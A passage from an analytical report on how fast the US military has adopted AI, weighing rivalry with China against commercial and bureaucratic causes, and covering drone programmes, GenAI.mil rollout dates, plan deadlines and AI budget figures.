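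Steckler gives few pairs of dates that allow such a comparison, and one of them counts against this view. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 to build a low-cost attack drone called LUCAS. American forces were flying it in combat less than a year later, whereas the Fire Scout took seven years from contract to operational clearance. The comparison is rough, since LUCAS is an expendable weapon modelled on an Iranian drone and the Fire Scout is a reusable helicopter. Steckler cites the episode as a reason to hire more small, specialised firms. It also shows that an American weapon can reach combat quickly without a total war, at least when the design is simple and already proven by others.

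### Whether drones are a fair test

The delays in drone programs may overstate those facing military AI in general. A planning tool doesn't need a factory, and a commander can try one without clearing airspace. Steckler accepts that navigation and mass production are problems specific to physical machines. He also expects software to be cheaper to test, and tools that do not kill anyone to face much lighter oversight.

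He replies that software still faces milder forms of the other obstacles. Language models sometimes invent facts, so officers hesitate to trust them with important decisions. Senior commanders also differ in how much they want to delegate. Lieutenant General Lawrence Ferguson, who leads the Army's special operations command, told senators in May 2026 that AI was "not a replacement for human decision-making". Better models may invent fewer facts, but a commander who wants to keep a decision will not necessarily hand it over to them.

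The best evidence for this reply comes from the Navy's fight with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024. A defence official told Steckler that the captain of a warship postponed installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. The ship was in a conflict zone, and the update needed no new factory or airframe. Steckler blames the delay on a lack of doctrine and training. This is one official's anecdote about a warship under threat of attack, where a software fault could kill people, so it does not suggest that office staff would be equally reluctant to try a chatbot.

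Software also depends on physical infrastructure. Steckler reports that Ukraine's cloud services, data centres and computers near the front are already under strain as its forces use more AI for targeting and coordination. The Pentagon has requested $4.2 billion for AI infrastructure, which Congress had not approved when he wrote. He expects construction to take years even if the White House waives some permits.

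## The view that adoption has other causes than rivalry

Sullivan and Steckler both treat a military threat as the main pressure on armed forces to adopt AI, but they differ over how much it can shorten the usual delay. On a third view, the threat mattered less than ordinary commercial causes. Companies were selling AI tools that were cheap, useful and familiar to many office workers, leaders told their staff to use them, and the vendors wanted governments as customers. If so, the Pentagon adopted chatbots for much the same reasons as an insurance company would, and officials who spoke of a race were giving a grand reason for something they were likely to do anyway.

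### Michael's explanation of the growth

The best evidence for this view comes from an official who also uses the rhetoric of an AI race. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, explained why the number of people using AI there had grown so much from 80,000 in December 2025. According to the transcript in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), he said that staff had not known where to find AI or what they could use it for, and that the rules were unclear. The Pentagon then made Google's Gemini available on its unclassified network to people who already used chatbots at home. Officials collected examples of good uses, such as drafting reports to Congress, and these spread through the department. In this part of his remarks, Michael described the change as catching up with what was "basic in the commercial world" and did not mention China.

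On 9 December 2025 staff got a new website, a well-known product, free training and an order to log in, so it is hard to tell which of these causes mattered most. Gemini was on GenAI.mil from the first day, as the War Department (2025) announced at the time. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* instead describes a weak launch followed by a surge once the Pentagon added Gemini, but the 80,000 were probably people using earlier tools. The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok later. A jump in use in the Pentagon's logs when ChatGPT arrived would be good evidence that a familiar product attracts people by itself.

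Nobody knows how many Pentagon staff already used chatbots at home. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, found that 76 per cent of the Americans used AI at home, and that 72 per cent of those also used it at work. In offices with poor access to approved tools, a third of the people who used AI at home never used it at work, which fits Michael's claim that staff were only waiting for the tools. Google, which sells Gemini to governments, sponsored the survey. Nation Thailand's *UAE tops world for generative AI use as Singapore follows close behind* (2026) reports a much lower estimate from Microsoft, that 28.3 per cent of all working-age Americans used generative AI in 2025. If the share among Pentagon staff was closer to Microsoft's figure, many users of GenAI.mil were new to chatbots, and the order and the training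 explain more of the adoption.

Use took off in December 2025, when the Pentagon opened an AI platform and told everyone to use it. Good products and rivalry with China both existed before then, so neither can explain the timing by itself. ChatGPT had been public for three years, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to China to 2017. The explanation therefore depends largely on why the Pentagon's leaders acted.

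### Whether rivalry lay behind the order

*Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reports that several Pentagon employees first saw GenAI.mil as a pop-up on their screens, and that some wondered whether it was a cybersecurity test until posters and a message from Hegseth reassured them. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) describes the message as a formal memorandum to the department's personnel. In it, Hegseth told staff to start using the platform immediately because, by mastering it, "we will outpace our adversaries".

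In the launch announcement, Michael said there was "no prize for second place" in the global AI race, and the department presented the platform as its response to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. That plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. The announcement therefore documents a link between the plan and the chatbot that reached Pentagon desktops about five months later.

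Michael's two accounts are compatible, because in December he was explaining why the Pentagon launched the platform and in June why people used it. Rivalry could explain the launch, while familiarity could explain the use. But the documents do not show what the Pentagon's leaders would have done without a Chinese competitor. Hegseth also promised in his message to make staff "more efficient", a reason any employer might give. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, connects the spread of AI in government with the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting initiative associated with Elon Musk. Technology companies were also offering federal agencies discounts. An administration that wanted to cut staff and could buy chatbots cheaply might well have issued the same order without a Chinese competitor.

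Michael did mention rivalry in his June remarks, when an audience member asked about safety. He said that an official who expects adversaries to use AI with "reckless abandon" will naturally accept more risk. But he added that America's lead in AI lets the Pentagon introduce it at a more reasonable pace, and that a major conflict over Taiwan would change how it used the technology. By this reasoning, a country that believes it is ahead can wait, which is closer to Steckler's position than to Hegseth's case for speed.

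### What industry gains from the race

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, argues that the idea of a US–China race wins AI companies government patronage and lets them portray regulation as a threat to the national interest. Companies have used the idea since the mid-2010s, including against a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust bills in 2022. More recently, according to the institute, the same reasoning has supported subsidies and direct investment.

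Transformer gives examples closer to government buying. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the race as a reason for the government to adopt more AI. Transformer also reports, citing the *New Yorker*, that OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a vast project to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere.

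In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) explain how race rhetoric could weaken scrutiny by helping to justify weaker safety tests for the sake of speed. Engineers normally judge a dangerous system against a risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone must act. During the Cold War, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, so an arms race with the Soviet Union did not rule out explicit safety limits. Governments have not agreed on a threshold for AI, and AI companies have instead used general tests of what a model can do. These tests cannot show whether a particular targeting system is safe where soldiers will use it.

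One of the paper's examples is Task Force Lima, which the Pentagon set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI. The task force ended when the Pentagon created an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, whose testing methods the paper found poorly documented. Eight months after the paper, the cell delivered the GenAI.mil chatbot. The concern about testing applies more strongly to weapons than to the chatbot, because a mistake in a targeting system does much more harm than one in an office memo. To show that race rhetoric sped up deployment, an analyst would also need to know how much time the weaker tests saved.

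Self-serving appeals to rivalry can still speed up adoption. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Sacks meant this as criticism, but if it is true, race rhetoric gets officials to approve projects they would otherwise delay, whoever profits from them. Khlaaf and Myers West also describe adoption as faster and less safe. They disagree with Hegseth mostly about who benefits and whether the speed is wise. The critique contradicts the first view only if lobbying changed which companies won contracts without bringing any system into use sooner.

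The AI Now Institute also reports that rivalry has hurt some companies. Limits on chip exports closed off a large market, which annoyed Nvidia and Oracle. At least some officials probably believed in the race, since they would have had little reason to impose rules that such powerful companies opposed if it were only a sales pitch.

### Competing over adoption

Scharre's idea of an "adoption competition" is milder. Like other scholars, he reserves the term "arms race" for rivalry that pushes defence spending above normal levels. In his interview with Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that a lead of six to 12 months for top American laboratories over Chinese ones would hardly matter if the American military was five or even ten years behind the laboratories in using what they make. He thinks it is unclear which country is better at adoption.

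Scharre gave the interview in October 2025, less than seven weeks before GenAI.mil opened. His estimate now looks too pessimistic for access to office chatbots, which the Pentagon offered to its whole workforce about three years after ChatGPT's release. It may still be right for uses that require new doctrine. Scharre only partly supports the third view, since he also sees rivalry as a reason to adopt AI.

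James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, gives rivalry a smaller role. In earlier arms races, one state built battleships or missiles and others responded in kind, but Lewis sees the creation of AI tools as largely a contest between businesses for revenue and market share. A government could still hurry to buy those tools out of fear of China, so this does not settle why governments adopt them. One way to check is to compare the timing, since government deployments should follow new products and price cuts rather than Chinese advances if commerce sets the pace.

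### Governments outside the rivalry

If good products and clear orders explain the growth, governments with no military rival should have seen it too, and there is some evidence that they did. In the ten countries Public First studied, 74 per cent of public servants used AI, and most of the adoption had happened in the past year. Its index, which also covers training and clarity of rules, ranked Singapore, Saudi Arabia and India highest and put the United States in a middle group with Britain, Brazil and South Africa. India has a military rivalry with China, but Brazil and South Africa have no comparable rivalry. Saudi leaders presented AI as modernisation and gave staff clear permission to use it, much as Michael described at the Pentagon.

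The growth also began before Hegseth's order. According to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 23 of 33 member governments used AI for internal processes in the 2023 survey, and 31 of 36 did in the 2025 survey. Even if all three added countries use AI, at least 28 of the original 33 do too. Chile and Luxembourg, which face no obvious military rival, are among the seven countries that use AI in all four areas of government the OECD measured. Governments that use generative AI often rely on commercial products such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, mostly for low-risk work such as drafting and summaries. But a country counts as a user if it has a single application, and the United States did not take part, so the survey cannot show whether Washington moved faster than others.

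A country without a military rival may still worry about falling behind economically. The AI Now Institute describes many governments competing to build AI industries and attract investment. The foreign evidence therefore suggests that rapid adoption does not require military rivalry, but it does not rule out other kinds of competition. Domestic aims may also matter in China. According to Transformer, the main priorities of China's AI+ Initiative, a national plan to spread AI through industry, are economic growth and coping with demographic problems.

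Adoption by American businesses fits this view less well. Rogelberg cites Census Bureau figures showing that 19.5 per cent of companies, and 36.1 per cent of establishments with more than 250 employees, used AI in May 2026. These figures count businesses rather than workers, so they are not comparable with the Pentagon's. But they suggest that a good product on the market is not enough for widespread adoption, and that an order from the top may make a large difference.

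The view is weakest for weapons. Michael's explanation does not extend to targeting software, because people do not learn to use it at home. Vendors' ambitions might help explain its adoption. OpenAI removed its ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons work in February 2025, which made more suppliers available. But vendors' ambitions are hard to separate from rivalry, because OpenAI increasingly justified its policy proposals on security grounds.

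### Where the three views part

The three views disagree on five points.

| Disputed point | Rivalry overrides the usual delays | The delays persist short of a major war | Adoption has other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did promises come with dates and money? | Yes, and systems arrived sooner as a result | Often, but organisations could not keep to the dates | Mainly for products that companies were already selling |
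| Is use deep? | Yes, and units are changing how they work | No, access is wide but work has changed little | Mainly in tasks for which people already used chatbots |
| Did armed forces move faster than others? | Yes, even with similar products | No, and they were slowest with weapons | No, once others had the same products and orders |
| Does rivalry also cause delay? | Less than it saves | Perhaps, in addition to ordinary delays | Perhaps, where it limits the choice of products |
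| What caused the change? | Fear of falling behind a rival | Simple products or the demands of war | Familiar products, leaders' orders and vendors' sales efforts |

Rivalry can also delay adoption. Michael said that companies in the Pentagon's drone competition must use more American parts at each stage, because the department wants to depend less on China. Rivalry therefore gives the Pentagon a reason to buy drones quickly but also restricts which drones it can buy.

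## Did the race language come with deadlines and money?

Deadlines and funding commit a government in a way that race language alone does not, because auditors can check whether a deadline was met and money given to one project can't go to another. Between 2023 and 2026, the United States issued five main plans on government or military use of AI. China issued two, which built on a 2017 plan. The American deadlines did not closely follow the race rhetoric. They were common before officials adopted that language, and the plan that most openly declared a race had hardly any.

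### The American plans

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks, most with a deadline counted in days. It dealt mainly with safety and responsible use, and mentioned foreign adversaries only in general terms. One task was to draft a memorandum on AI and national security within 270 days. Biden signed the memorandum in October 2024. He warned in it that the United States could lose ground to strategic competitors if it was slow to use AI. He also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI.

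Neither document came with new money, because only Congress can appropriate it. A president can tell agencies to spend money they already have, or ask Congress for more. The same limit applies to every American plan that followed, so any new funds have to appear in the budget.

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Unlike most of the other American plans, it discusses China by name, including Chinese influence in the international bodies that set technical standards. It recommends more than 90 actions. For the Pentagon, these include a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems and priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. The plan gives almost no dates or dollar amounts, but at least one program, GenAI.mil, still launched quickly.

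Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026 was much more specific. He listed seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader who had to show progress every month. Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, to help manage battles. Ender's Foundry builds simulations, and Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth described Project Grant only as moving deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", which leaves its purpose unclear. The last two are GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, which covers AI agents for office work.

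The intended users of each project had to give a first demonstration within six months, a lesser requirement than deployment. The deadline had little effect on GenAI.mil, because the platform had opened a month before Hegseth signed the strategy. He set deadlines of 30 to 180 days for other orders, such as naming an officer in each command to lead on AI. He also ordered the CDAO to measure use of AI systems, but he set no target for the share of staff using them by a given date.

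The Department of War strategy promises "substantial resources" for computing, to be drawn from a reserve of withheld budget called the Joint Acceleration Reserve and from the 2025 tax and spending law known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. The Office of Management and Budget puts that law's contribution to defence in 2026 at $151.5 billion. But the strategy does not show how much of this money would go to the seven projects. In 2022, GAO similarly found that the Pentagon's nine AI-related strategies and plans lacked full descriptions of resources. Sullivan notes that the 2026 strategy has classified annexes, which may contain some of the missing detail.

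Hegseth wrote that the United States already had a lead "over our adversaries", and he used the phrase "the AI arms race" in a passage about software design. He did not name a rival country.

Trump's national security memorandum, NSPM-11, replaced Biden's on 5 June 2026. It also names no country, only "our competitors". Trump gave officials 90 days to update the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, write rules for AI on national security systems and produce a roadmap for computing power. They had 120 days to revise their buying procedures, start sharing data and models across agencies, and put a training curriculum in place. Most of these orders call for documents, so agencies could meet most of the deadlines without delivering a working system. The whole memorandum is subject to the availability of appropriations.

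Trump and Hegseth both measured speed against the commercial market. Trump told agencies to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff, and Hegseth's 30-day target for new models starts at their public release. Neither asked the armed forces to match a particular Chinese system. This fits the view that commercial products determine the pace of government deployment, although officials may have chosen this measure because a ChatGPT release is easier to see than a Chinese deployment.

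Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the leaders of Project Agincourt, a Pentagon effort, had issued a memo setting deadlines for the new command. Hegseth had proposed the command exactly two months before the memo.

### The Chinese plans

China's State Council published its main AI plan in July 2017, years before ChatGPT. It described AI as a new focus of international competition and set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, when China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation. The dated targets that outsiders can check are for the core AI industry, which was to be worth more than 400 billion yuan (roughly $56 billion) a year by 2025 and 1 trillion yuan by 2030. The plan also encouraged the use of AI in military command and equipment, but set no deadline for units to have it. It called for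 public and private investment but gave no total.

The State Council's "AI Plus" opinion of August 2025 is mostly about adoption. It sets targets for the use of new smart devices, AI agents and similar products to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, in fields including industry, consumer products, public services and government. None of the American plans has a comparable target. The State Council did not say what these are percentages of, so officials could report success whether 70 per cent of companies had one AI tool each or 70 per cent of workers used AI every week, though the second would be a much stronger result. The opinion names no rival and describes AI as a public good that should benefit all countries. It calls for more financial support but gives no amount.

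The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, comes closer to the American tone. Communist Party leaders' recommendations for the plan, issued in October 2025, described competition between major powers as more complex and intense, and called for China to lead in industrial uses of AI. They also told the PLA to keep combining mechanised equipment, information networks and AI. The PLA calls the last stage of this modernisation, the adoption of AI, "intelligentization". The recommendations repeated the PLA's existing goal for its centenary in 2027, but that goal covers the modernisation of the whole force and includes no specific requirement for AI.

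Chinese leaders set dates for civilian adoption of AI but no public deadlines for its military use. The PLA's internal orders are secret, so it may have deadlines that haven't been published.

### Deadlines that have fallen due

The table lists the main commitments due by early December 2026. Those marked "unknown" may have been met, since agencies can carry out an order without announcing it.

| Due | Commitment | Source of the deadline | Result |
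|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Draft a national security memorandum on AI | Biden's 2023 order | Met, according to the White House |
| August 2025 | Deliver several thousand autonomous systems | Replicator programme | Missed |
| End of 2025 | Core AI industry worth over 400 billion yuan | China's 2017 plan | Met, on official figures |
| 8 February 2026 | Name AI leads, pick three follow-on projects and hand over data catalogues | Hegseth's strategy | Unknown |
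| 10 March 2026 | Submit plans for hiring AI specialists | Hegseth's strategy | Unknown |
| 9 April 2026 | Set benchmarks for the objectivity of AI models | Hegseth's strategy | Unknown |
| 8 July 2026 | Put "any lawful use" terms in all contracts for AI services | Hegseth's strategy | Unknown, with partial evidence |
| 9 July 2026 | Hold first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects | Hegseth's strategy | Missed, according to Kane and Chaudhry |
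| 3 September 2026 | Update the directive on autonomous weapons | NSPM-11 | Unknown |
| 3 October 2026 | Revise buying procedures and start data and model exchanges | NSPM-11 | Unknown |

The evidence on "any lawful use" terms is partial. The Next Web reported that seven companies had signed agreements for classified work without the restrictions Anthropic had wanted. This shows that large suppliers accepted such terms, but not that the Pentagon put them into every contract.

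Few of the American results are known. Officials met the deadline for a document and missed the Replicator deadline for equipment. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon also missed its deadline for first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects, although one of the seven, GenAI.mil, was already in wide use. These cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they fit Steckler's expectation that orders from the top change paperwork sooner than they change what units can use. A missed deadline can still speed up a project, as in the earlier example of a six-year project finished in three years. The Chinese target is the weakest measure of adoption, because an industry can grow by selling products that its customers barely use. Official estimates put China's core AI industry at more than twice the target, but officials may not have used the same definition of "core" throughout.

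The Pentagon has been slow to keep older safety promises. Oliverio, citing GAO, reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026. The council in charge of that work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. The gap in meetings began before Trump took office, so the race language of 2025 and 2026 cannot have started it, but a lack of staff and the secretary's push for speed may have made it harder to catch up.

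Deadlines can also be dangerous when money depends on them. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre describes the development of the V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. The case predates military AI and the current rivalry with China, so it suggests that a funding deadline alone can lead officials to cut testing.

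### What the AI budget figures cover

The two sums often cited as American military spending on AI, $13.4 billion in the request for fiscal 2026 and $54.6 billion in the request for fiscal 2027, cover different things. The arithmetic is correct, but this limits any comparison between them, such as the rough one in The Next Web, which suggests that spending quadrupled in a year and that AI's share of the defence budget rose from 1.3 to 3.6 per cent.

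Most of the $13.4 billion was for vehicles. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon wanted $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft and about $2.6 billion for machines that operate on land, on the water and underwater. Another $1.2 billion was for software and connecting the systems. A defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* called this software "a central brain". The total includes remotely operated aircraft, which may have little or no AI on board.

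The $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI is a total compiled from many programmes. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found the money scattered through the budget, although MeriTalk describes it as the first separate budget line for autonomy and AI. The total can miss AI that nobody labelled as autonomy, such as chatbots or software for analysing intelligence. The request has a separate $200 million for AI and automation, which MeriTalk connects with the Pentagon's effort to pass a financial audit by the end of 2028.

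The $54.6 billion is a request for one office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which tests drones and other systems with American commandos. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives the office's budget for the year before, 2026, as $225.9 million. The request is about 240 times that amount, though part of the increase may come from moving drone work into this office from elsewhere.

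| Fiscal year | Amount | What it covers | Share of the defence total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $5 billion | Estimated AI research and development | 0.7% |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems, mostly aircraft | 1.3% |
| 2026 | $1.2 billion | Autonomy software and links between systems | 0.1% |
| 2026 | $225.9 million | Defense Autonomous Working Group | 0.02% |
| 2027 | $54.6 billion | Defense Autonomous Working Group (request) | 3.6% |

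A fairer comparison uses all the money for drones and for defences against them. The 2026 request had $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone equipment, together 1.6 per cent of the total. The $75 billion that Bloomberg Government reports for 2027 is 5 per cent of that year's total. These categories may not match exactly either, but the figures suggest the Pentagon did plan a large shift towards drones. They are a poor measure of AI in the narrower sense, for which the nearly $30 billion requested for AI computing, about 2 per cent of the 2027 total, is probably a better guide.

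Much of the 2027 money also depended on a law that Congress had yet to pass. Defense Daily (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted most of the increase for drones and industry to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requested $350 billion by this route, including $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy". So the race language came with a very large request for 2027, but a request is weaker evidence of commitment than money spent.

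### Whether the spending amounts to an arms race

Scharre takes his test for an arms race from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined one as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries at the same time. The countries must have roughly comparable power and closely connected foreign and defence policies, and the growth must come from the rivalry rather than domestic causes. Military spending normally grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race it grows by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by as much as 20 to 25 per cent.

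In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about power and policy. He found that AI did not meet the spending condition, because the $5 billion that Bloomberg Government estimated for AI research in 2020 was far too little to drive up a budget of more than $700 billion. He also objected that AI is a general technology like electricity, not a weapon that governments can count like missiles.

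The test applies to growth in the whole military budget, so a larger share for AI is not enough to meet it. Growth in the American budget is now close to or above the threshold. The 2026 request was 13 per cent higher than the amount enacted for 2025, which would be a real increase of just under 10 per cent with inflation at 3 per cent. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion, which the Congressional Research Service calculates is 44 per cent more than the $1.01 trillion enacted for 2026. If Congress agreed, the real increase would be about 40 per cent.

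This overstates how fast spending would grow. Wallace's test uses actual outlays, but Congress grants permission to spend, and the Pentagon may take years to pay the money out. The increase may also be temporary, whereas an arms race in Wallace's sense would normally keep pushing budgets up. White House projections reported by Breaking Defense (2026) show the $1.5 trillion total for national defence, which includes some spending outside the Pentagon, falling to $1.28 trillion in a later year.

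AI is also a small part of the increase. Even if all spending on the Defense Autonomous Working Group, the Pentagon's drone office, counts as AI spending, its increase of about $54 billion would be 12 per cent of the Pentagon's extra $441 billion. Without that office, the Pentagon's budget would still grow by 38 per cent. The request also includes $48.7 billion for critical minerals, almost as much as for the drone office, and $47 billion for munitions. Scharre's conclusion about AI therefore still holds for the United States, although his original evidence, the 0.7 per cent share, is out of date.

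The increase has several causes. The Department of Defense's *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* says the extra money would help "combat China's unprecedented military buildup", but it also mentions border security and missile threats. The summary of the 2027 overview names no country, and part of the money is for bringing industries back to the United States, which is at least partly a domestic aim. The war with Iran is another cause. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a separate request for that war could include weapons already listed in the 2027 budget.

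China's military AI spending is harder to measure. Beijing announces a total defence budget each year but does not say how much goes to AI. State companies, universities and local governments also pay for research that the PLA can use, and much of it has civilian uses too. The PLA's published requests for bids leave out classified work and major weapons, so adding up their budgets would not give the full total. No Chinese figure is comparable to the $13.4 billion or the $54.6 billion, and nobody can say which country spends the larger share of its military budget on AI.

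China's total military budget allows a rough version of the test. Beijing announced increases of 7.2 per cent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is faster than Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for an arms race. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China spends 40 to 90 per cent more than it announces. This unannounced spending changes the result only if it grows faster than the public budget. If true spending were one and a half times the announced amount, the unannounced third would have to grow by almost 16 per cent a year to bring total growth to 10 per cent. That is possible, but no public evidence shows it. On the available figures, only American military spending is growing at close to the rate of an arms race, and most of that growth has little to do with AI.

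## Pentagon contracts and the department-wide chatbot: how fast and how deep?

The Pentagon's most publicised AI contracts account for almost none of this spending. In June and July 2025 the CDAO awarded contracts to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, four frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general AI models). It announced a ceiling of $200 million for each company but committed just under $2 million. Products from three of the four later appeared on GenAI.mil. The exact dates of the awards and launches show how long the Pentagon took to get from a contract to a working chatbot.

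### What the Pentagon ordered

All four awards are prototype other transaction agreements. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as legally binding agreements that let the Pentagon fund research and prototypes without following all the rules for ordinary contracts.

The federal records of the four awards are nearly identical. OpenAI's (HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*) has a start date of 16 June 2025 and $1,999,998 committed. Google's (HigherGov's *HQ08832590013*) and Anthropic's (HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*) start on 15 July and show the same sum. The fourth, HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, lists AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company. This is almost certainly xAI's award, because the CDAO announced only four and the other three companies have their own entries.

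Altogether, the Pentagon committed about $8 million of a possible $800 million. The OpenAI entry dates from March 2026, by which time the agreement's potential value had increased by $1. The other three entries date from August 2025, so they may omit later payments.

Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* noted at the time that the full $800 million depended on options the CDAO might never use. Even that sum would have been small for the companies. OpenAI, for example, had raised $40 billion in March 2025. OpenAI and xAI used their awards to announce new business units for government customers, which suggests that they cared more about entering a large market than about the first payment.

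In its July announcement, CDAO (2025) said it wanted "agentic AI workflows", meaning work done by AI agents. The work it ordered had little to do with an office chatbot. OpenAI listed three areas for its prototypes: health care for service members and their families, data on weapons programmes and purchases, and cyber defence. The public descriptions of the other awards are vaguer. Anthropic said it would prototype capabilities that "advance U.S. national security", and the Pentagon mentioned both combat and office work in its notices for all four awards.

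The CDAO treated general access to chatbots as a separate task and had already begun it. It said the combatant commands (the headquarters that run American operations around the world), the Joint Staff and the Secretary's office could use many commercial models through an Army service powered by the company Ask Sage. Other staff could use models built into data platforms such as the Maven Smart System.

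The version of Gemini that appeared on GenAI.mil, Gemini for Government, came out of a government-wide deal with Google that GSA (2025) announced on 21 August. The Pentagon may therefore not have bought it through the July 2025 agreement, though it is unclear which agreement it used to pay for it. If the count starts from the GSA deal, Google's lag was 110 days instead of 148.

### From contract to access

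| Company | Award announced | Available on GenAI.mil | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 14 July 2025 | 9 December 2025 | 148 days |
| xAI | 14 July 2025 | 31 August 2026 | 413 days |
| OpenAI | 16 June 2025 | 31 August 2026 | 441 days |
| Anthropic | 14 July 2025 | Not by 31 August 2026 | More than 413 days |

OpenAI signed first and waited longest of the three companies that reached the platform. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT was coming. In June, OpenAI expected to launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). Staff got ChatGPT on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement and about eight weeks later than OpenAI had expected.

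Grok, xAI's chatbot, arrived the same day (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's Claude was never added because of a dispute over limits on its use. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the Pentagon used Claude elsewhere for intelligence analysis and operational planning until the end of February 2026. The lags in the table therefore apply to a single platform, and a company missing from it may still have been supplying the Pentagon.

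Google's December 2025 launch came after 148 days, by far the shortest wait of the four. With Anthropic included, the median wait was at least 413 days. Citing only Google's figure would repeat the mistake described earlier of averaging only the projects that finished early.

All four companies signed the same kind of agreement with the same office within a month of each other, and they faced the same Chinese competition and political pressure for speed. Yet OpenAI waited three times as long as Google. Rivalry cannot explain that difference, though all four might have waited longer without it. On the day ChatGPT arrived, a Pentagon official told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed" and deploying AI faster than its adversaries could adapt.

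Google's short lag also covers only the end of a longer process. In August 2023 the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to study generative AI. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* reports that some experts were then calling for a pause in the technology's development, and that Pentagon leaders argued against one because it could let adversaries get ahead. The task force studied the technology for almost 18 months before endorsing further investment, according to Breaking Defense. GenAI.mil launched about 28 months after the task force was created. Officials were already citing rivalry at the start of that period, but the argument did not get a chatbot to the whole workforce quickly.

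### What Impact Level 5 covers

The most likely reason for Google's lead is security authorization. The Pentagon sorts cloud services into Impact Levels by how sensitive their data is. Impact Level 5, the highest for unclassified material, covers controlled unclassified information, which staff must protect even though it is not secret. An officer may paste an internal order into a chatbot authorized at this level, but not into the public version of ChatGPT.

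The approval covers the servers and surrounding services as well as the model, so a company must offer a version of its product, separate from its consumer website, that runs in an approved environment. Google had much of this in place. At the launch, Google Cloud (2025) said its commercial cloud was already authorized at Impact Level 5 and at the "High" level of FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use. According to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026), OpenAI's product went live only "after months of security testing".

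Besides the security review, negotiations over contract terms or a shortage of computing power could also have delayed ChatGPT. Without dates for the start and end of the review, it is hard to say how much each contributed. The 203-day wait looks ordinary by the Pentagon's standards. In the mid-2026 survey that Kane and Chaudhry cite, no decision-maker reported a security authorization in less than six months.

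Hegseth's 30-day target for new models does not fully apply to ChatGPT, because the whole product needed approval. Now that ChatGPT is approved, a fairer test is how soon after release Pentagon staff get each new OpenAI model.

Impact Level 5 is about protecting data. It is not evidence that a chatbot's answers are correct.

### How many people use it

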